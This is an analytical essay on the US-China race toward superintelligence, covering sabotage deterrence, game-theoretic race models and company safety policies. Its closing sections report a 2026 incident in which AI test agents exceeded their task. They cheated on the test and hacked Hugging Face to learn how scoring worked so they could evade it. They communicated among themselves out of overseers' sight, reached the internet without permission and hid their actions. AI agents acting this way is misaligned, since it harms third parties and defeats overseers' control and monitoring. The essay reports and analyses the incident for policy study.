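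If the United States finishes first anyway, it will own a system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power, so losing control of that system would threaten the country's survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap in capability makes losing control more likely, because methods that controlled last month's system might fail on this month's. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

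Even if the Americans keep control of a superintelligence, winning the race might destroy the democracy they meant to protect. A few people in one company or one part of the government would command a power that no army could resist. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. An obedient superintelligence would carry one out unless its designers had trained it to put the constitution above its operators, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried, secret project would do this well.

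Of the three dangers, only war depends on China understanding the stakes, and it is the one a defender of racing can most easily dispute. Washington might reasonably fear a future Chinese project while Beijing still considers superintelligence science fiction, and it could use that time to get ahead. The claim that an unaware China gives America no reason to race doesn't account for this possibility. But the time would be hard to use, because a congressional commission that publicly calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI helps alert Beijing to the stakes.

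A defender of racing can also settle for subnuclear dominance, which would give China much less reason to risk a nuclear war but would make coming first less valuable. If the country that comes second keeps its nuclear weapons and can catch up later, the United States can tolerate being second for a few months and has less reason to accept extra danger to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of why a government might race despite all this. The government in their example believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the government cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. The 20 per cent figure is the weak point, because China's decision depends partly on what it expects America to do. Katzke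 and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but will race if they expect the other to.

A defender has to answer the other two dangers by arguing about how likely they are. If superintelligence proves easier to control than the critics fear, the second danger shrinks. A citizen may also prefer the risk of an American dictatorship to domination by a Chinese government that already lacks democratic checks. Neither reply supports haste itself, because safety tests and legal limits on the project's leaders both take time.

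### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on the rival's motive to attack. They argue that states can sabotage a large AI project so easily that no state can expect to complete a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deterred nuclear war, and they think it already describes the relationship between the AI powers.

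A state would first spy to find out what its rival was building. It could then covertly sabotage the project, using hackers or bribed employees to corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame an ordinary bug. If sabotage failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. After that it could bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it would rarely need to. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

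They do not believe the leader could protect itself. No present defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage the project. They advise governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty, because a state whose project was safe from sabotage would no longer have to hold back. They also want governments to tell each other what would trigger an attack, place data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

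*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These give only limited support to MAIM, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its bomb anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also states that a stable stand-off would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and to be able to sabotage them.

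Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Missiles can be photographed and counted, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence. A government might bomb the wrong building or overlook a real project. Both governments would also have to believe in the scheme already, because a threat of sabotage can't deter leaders who don't see their own project as provocative. As for ability, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in recent wars between countries with strong cyber forces. A well-guarded project might also use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. If hacking stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and the stand-off would become much more dangerous.

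Even successful sabotage would only cause a delay. Better chips and more efficient methods would continue to spread, and at some point a state could train dangerous AI without a giant data centre that a rival could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more dangerous.

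Other critics share these doubts. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in a 2025 essay that *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue persuasively that the United States could not assume its rivals would leave a superintelligence project alone, but it is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would reliably stop one.

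### Whether China would attack, and the place of Taiwan

There is little historical reason to expect a state to attack a nuclear power's territory directly to stop a research project. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack.

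They make an exception for a government that can see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. It might risk nuclear war over the change in the balance of power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The risk of attack would then be low for years and rise sharply near the end of the race, when the leading country was also under the most pressure to hurry.

Taiwan is another possible target for China. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on. China claims the island as its own territory and could blockade it without attacking American soil. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A blockade would do little to stop an almost finished project, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would do more damage to a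 project that was years away and needed several more generations of chips. China would also hurt itself, but the more American export controls cut it off from Taiwan's best chips, the less it would have to lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more advanced chips in the United States. This is one of the few measures that would help whether or not superintelligence proves decisive, because the American economy needs the chips.

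### Losing, fighting or losing control

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of a race into three kinds: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. When American politicians talk about winning, it is easy to forget that at most one side can come first, and that it might not be the United States.

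War could also come without a deliberate attack on a data centre. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count aircraft, so each may overestimate its own strength. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, and both might expect to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country that feared losing its deterrent might let a computer decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as the "dead hand". A country that believed AI could find its missiles might be quicker to fire them, even if it was mistaken. So the race could make nuclear war more likely even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrents.

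The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, draws the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. She argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so getting there faster could make the world more stable. A shorter period would give governments fewer chances to miscalculate, but also less time to agree on rules or set up reliable ways to talk in a crisis. Her argument also works only if the arrival of AGI settles the balance of power. If one country arrived first and the other feared for its survival, the most dangerous period would start then.

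Loss of control differs from the other two dangers because no country would benefit from it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This shows that the fear is common among people who know the technology, though a survey can't establish whether they are right.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with a decision from the original Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for superintelligence, so a government that adopted Compton's limit could not show that it had met it.

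## What formal models say about racing and safety

Critics of an AI race expect it to make developers careless. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when neglecting safety would be rational and what would change that. Nobody has measured how much speed real governments would gain by doing so, or how much they would mind losing the race. The percentages below are therefore useful for comparing different kinds of race, but they are not forecasts.

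### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later researchers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, c. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
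3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

In a race between n teams, each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

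The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons safety altogether gains one point. If μ is 10, one point seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if μ is 0.1, it outweighs any difference in skill.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

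Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A laboratory may know its staff and budget, for example, but not which research will lead to powerful AI. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. Gain and loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

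If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because carelessness harms a team only if it wins and a weak team seldom expects to win. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), or c/(1 + e) when there are two teams. The stronger team always wins, and when μ = 1 the stronger of two teams has an average capability of two-thirds. The winner's average safety is therefore one-third when e = 1, so the risk is 67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when e = 0.5.

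When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the follower must set its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader's safety is s and enmity is e, the follower would win with a safety of just under s − lead, while accepting defeat would give it s × (1 − e). It prefers defeat as long as s is no greater than lead/e, so the leader can set its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 20 per cent if enmity is 1, 40 per cent if enmity is 0.5, and 100 per cent if enmity is 0.2. The average lead between two teams is one-third when μ = 1, so the risk is again 67 per cent at full enmity, and 42 per cent at an enmity of 0.5.

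The general formulas for the probability of disaster are:

| What the teams know | If μ is small | If μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(en), for μ below en | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for μ below en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], for μ below e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

With μ = 1, they give these risks:

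| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own known | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A third team makes every one of these races more dangerous. With public capabilities, for example, the average lead shrinks from a third to a quarter, which leaves the leader less room for safety. But a third team can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that race, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

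### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

The most surprising result of the 2013 model is that a race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners will help. But governments can't choose this ignorance, since they usually have some idea of their own strength, so the more practical comparison is between a race in which each side knows only its own capability and one in which both capabilities are public.

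Whether openness is safer depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent with openness and 56 per cent without it. If μ is 2 instead, the risk is 23 per cent with openness and 19 per cent without it. Risk falls faster as μ grows when capabilities are private, because a dangerous winner then appears only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the two teams being close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

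In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. "Decisiveness" is their term for how strongly a small lead in score affects the result. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and near certainty when it is 100. If luck matters a lot, sacrificing safety improves a team's chances only slightly, and both sides take more care.

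Luck also changes the result about openness. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies mainly to bitter races that a small lead would decide. Someone who expects a few months' lead in superintelligence to decide the contest has more reason to worry about openness than someone who expects a long contest with many surprises.

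Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In one, the missile gap, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about his country's missile production, hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans could not check the claim and built faster instead. Sputnik publicly proved Soviet ability, and the Americans, who were close behind, launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and provoked no race. The cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge. The cases also show mainly whether states built faster, not whether they took less care.

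### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Public debate mostly uses simpler games, in which each country either races or holds back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, shows how one set of rules can produce two very different games. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff A and the second receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If one keeps to an ordinary pace while its rival accelerates, its chance of coming first drops to x. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of disaster.

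Suppose that A is 10, B is 4, x is 20 per cent and c is 1. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

| | China keeps an ordinary pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps an ordinary pace** | 7, 7 | 4.2, 7.8 |
| **US accelerates** | 7.8, 4.2 | 6, 6 |

Accelerating raises the United States' payoff from 7 to 7.8 if China holds back, and from 4.2 to 6 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 6, although each would get 7 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

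If the cost of added risk is 3 instead, the payoffs become:

| | China keeps an ordinary pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps an ordinary pace** | 7, 7 | 2.2, 5.8 |
| **US accelerates** | 5.8, 2.2 | 4, 4 |

Each country now does better by matching what the other does. If the other holds back, holding back yields 7 and accelerating yields 5.8. If the other accelerates, accelerating yields 4 and holding back yields 2.2. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, which makes this the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman believe describes superintelligence. The game becomes a trust dilemma when c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 1.8 here.

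A trust dilemma can still be hard to escape. With the payoffs in the second table, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use more favourable payoffs in their illustration: 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for its restrained rival. With those payoffs, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Inspections could make each side more confident without changing the payoffs, because each would see whether the other was holding back.

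Both governments also have to believe that the danger is serious. If Washington rates the danger at 3 and Beijing rates it at 1, Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, and Washington's best response is to accelerate too. Better inspections would not help, since they would only confirm that Beijing was accelerating.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, offers a test for telling the two games apart. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster. If one side holds back, the other does better to hold back too when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent.

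This formula leaves out how bad defeat would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. A strong fear of Chinese victory is therefore not enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean a country needs more trust in its rival before holding back, because misplaced trust would have worse consequences.

Governments can also revise their choices as they go. In a repeated version of the RAND game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn returns from less advanced AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development earns more in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, provided it can detect cheating. But if faster developers earn more from each new product, these returns encourage racing. The threat also weakens if AGI seems close, because fewer rounds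 are left to punish cheating. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) considers risks that accumulate during a race, which could give both countries another reason to cooperate.

### When pausing serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a government that cares only about itself would pause the development of superintelligence. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 that had not gone through peer review, and two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. They describe a contest between two states with four variables:

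- the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's advantage over the follower;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on the gap.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and a state that races has a level of 0.85, so there is a 15 per cent risk of disaster if a racing state wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The researchers surveyed were judging advanced AI in general, not the difference between racing and pausing, so the 15 per cent is an assumption, as is the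 zero risk for a state that pauses.

Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four situations:

| Situation | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears disaster enough to pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to do what it expects the other to do |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader can afford caution, but the follower sees a chance to overtake |
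| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than the added risk |

In the formulas in the paper's appendix, whether the states race or pause depends heavily on the lead. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two level states both race when C is below 1.6, face a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause when it is above 8.9. If the leader has an advantage of 0.2, both race only when C is below about 1.4. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, and above about 3.6 both pause.

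With that advantage, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses alone, its chance falls to 62 per cent and the follower's rises to 38. But the risk of disaster falls from 15 per cent to about 6, because only the follower's victory would now be dangerous. Within this range of C, the leader is better off pausing even if it knows its rival won't. This is the most important result for American policy, because people often dismiss a one-sided slowdown as irrational. But it holds only if the lead is large compared with the speed a state gains by racing, and nobody knows how to convert the present American lead of months into a value of Δ.

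More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. When two states are level, doubling the uncertainty (σ) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the prize (W) to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues say their model differs from the 2013 one by letting the cost of disaster exceed the value of victory. This is a smaller change than it looks, because disaster was already worse than defeat in the 2013 model whenever enmity was below 1. Enmity in that model equals W/(1 + C) in the new variables, so with W = 1, a cost C of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.38, and a cost of 8.9 to about 0.10. The new situations come mainly from making states choose between racing and a full pause, with nothing in between.

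In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The "pause" is therefore more like a delay that makes the technology safe than a permanent ban. The case for pausing would be weaker if some of the danger remained once the pause ended.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so mutual restraint may be closer than people assume. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed; the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year; the creation of national AI safety institutes; and Biden's executive order on AI. These examples show that concern spread, but Trump rescinded the executive order.

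### When a follower becomes desperate

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a larger lead always allows the leader more safety. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a larger lead can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, states learn about a technology over time and choose in each period whether to use what they have or wait until they understand it better.

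If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much hope of winning, the follower waits, and the danger increases as it catches up. But if enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, the follower uses it too early. The leader may then rush as well, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In this case the risk falls if the follower catches up, because it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better.

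This complicates the common American view that a larger lead over China is necessarily safer. Much depends on whether a larger lead would persuade China to give up or make it desperate. The three researchers don't recommend helping a rival catch up as a general policy, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

They also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, they varied the chance that a state causes a disaster when it uses the most powerful version it can build. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both states use that version at every stage. Above 20 per cent, neither does so until it has mastered the technology. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore encourage both states to take a risk they had been avoiding. The effect disappears if the improvement is large enough, or if both states would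 have used the technology anyway. Safety researchers therefore have little reason to hold back their work if governments already intend to race at full speed.

The gap between rivals also affects what they can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap.

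### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The most robust result, found in both the 2013 model and the work of Stafford and his co-authors, is that greater enmity never makes a race safer and in many cases makes it more dangerous. The RAND and moratorium models give similar results, since a larger gap between the winner's and the loser's payoffs strengthens the motive to race. The results about openness, the size of the lead and safer technology are less reliable, because each can reverse when the numbers or the rules change.

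Most of these researchers assume a single finish line, after which the loser stops. If AI improves in many small steps, the motive to race is weaker. A follower might do better by learning from the leader's mistakes, a possibility that the RAND researchers leave for future work. But a race that continues after the first success can also be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and his co-authors consider a race in which both sides run risky tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. Each side then benefits less from its own care, because its rival's carelessness can still ruin the result. In the 2013 example with unknown capabilities, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent if both sides' precautions count equally.

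Another assumption in the 2013 model is that safety always slows a developer down, with each point of safety taking away exactly one point in the race. Some real precautions may slow a developer less than that or even help it, since an AI system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. According to the RAND report, haste could also cause accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the hasty country down. Competition would not discourage precautions that help a developer as much as they slow it down, but it would still discourage those that cause long delays, such as months of testing before a release. The 2013 warning applies to that second group, not to safety work as a whole.

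The models of competing countries also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In reality, American companies race against one another as well as against Chinese ones, and an American president may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. If each company counts as a separate team, the result about a third team suggests that rivalry within the United States adds to the danger. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then help only as far as each government could make its own companies comply. Merging the American laboratories into one project would reduce the number of racers, and "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) recommends mergers. But its model leaves out the power that such a project would give its leaders and the possibility that a rival might attack it.

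## Going faster: the case for speed and what competition has done to safety work

If the formal models are right, competitors will neglect the precautions that slow them down. Some evidence for this comes from 2025 and 2026, when two leading AI companies rewrote their safety policies with competitors in mind and several companies had tests go badly wrong.

### Why a careful country might still hurry

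The best reason for speed is that a careful developer who stops may leave AI development to careless ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The same could happen to a country that paused, since American laws and researchers would have less influence if the leading models came from elsewhere.

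But every developer can make this argument, because each thinks it is the careful one. The argument also supports staying near the front more than trying to pull ahead, since a company a month behind the leader still has very capable models to study.

Defence against cyberattacks is another real need. OpenAI's models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and the company expects many others, including open-weight ones, to catch up soon. If America is some months ahead, its banks, hospitals and armed forces can use that time to find their own weaknesses first, but only if they have access to the best models. Defenders may lack that access. When Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, came under attack in July 2026, it said it was forced to use a Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026).

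Leading developers also influence the rules. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic (2026) says the same principles then informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, which require developers to publish such policies. Few would have copied a company far behind the frontier, and a country whose companies fall behind will probably lose influence for the same reason. Money is also at stake. AP reports that President Trump sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

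These needs are real, but many of them have little to do with how fast companies develop more capable models. The government can approve power stations sooner, and armies and hospitals can adopt existing models sooner, without any laboratory shortening a safety test. Speed conflicts with safety mainly when a company trains or releases a more capable model before it understands the last one.

### Safety policies written with rivals in mind

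In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under a new clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a response to changes at the frontier and set four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

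The clause drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for comment. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. A company could also meet the last condition while lowering its standards, as long as they stayed slightly higher than a careless rival's. Still, the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its standards and doesn't show that it has done so.

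The evidence about testing is more direct. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't always worse, and OpenAI was relying more on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Its handling of GPT-4o in 2024 is harder to defend. The Sun Journal reported that the company invited employees to a launch party before safety testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," said one person, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation.

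Anthropic made the bigger change. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet. Competition was one reason. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

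Another of Anthropic's reasons was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real materials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic also said that some future safeguards were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting against top-priority hacking by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

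These are good reasons to rewrite the policy, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous might equally decide to wait. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice.

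Anthropic replaced it with a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case people worry about most. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader can pause alone only if its lead is large enough.

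Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He adds that blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplifies but doesn't seem wrong.

Competition can also improve safety policies, as it did when other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's first one. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and that the burden was manageable. Companies seem willing to copy one another's precautions when the burden is small. The promise to stop was harder to keep, and Anthropic decided it could not do so on its own.

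### The 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Many copies ran at once as agents, each working on its own task and supposedly cut off from the internet and from each other. In May some of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service, and one found a way onto the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face.

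OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack peaked.

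No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass the test, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to notice. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check they were trying to evade, so the attack gained them nothing. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

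According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In one case Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In September Anthropic disclosed another intrusion, and a group of researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind an attack on a popular software service in May.

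### Whether haste was a cause

In its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed the models' behavior, weaker safeguards on internal tests, and its slow response to early warnings. It did not list haste as a cause. During training, some models had received rewards after getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it again.

The details are consistent with haste, but also with ordinary neglect. OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to bad behaviour. It used this software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack computer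 systems in this kind of test. OpenAI left out protections it already had, and using them would probably have taken little time. The formal models are about precautions that slow a developer down, so they don't explain this failure very well.

The response to the warnings looks more like a result of time pressure. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, and they decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The managers who dealt with the outage had not understood what the message board meant. Finding out would have taken time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was in a hurry to restart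 the tests.

More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic to build the best models for cyber security. Some said OpenAI had received warnings that this could lead to a runaway hacking incident, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. These sources are anonymous and may have had grievances, but there were several of them.

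Newport, a sceptic about the danger, also blames competition. In a blog post soon after the break-in, he argued that no AI had gone rogue, because the software was built to break into systems and had broken into the wrong one. He thought the real problem was that OpenAI had become sloppy in trying to catch up with Anthropic. The reports published in August don't undermine that charge, but they weaken his claim that no AI had gone rogue, since the agents co-operated without permission, hid what they had done and sometimes noted that they were exceeding their task.

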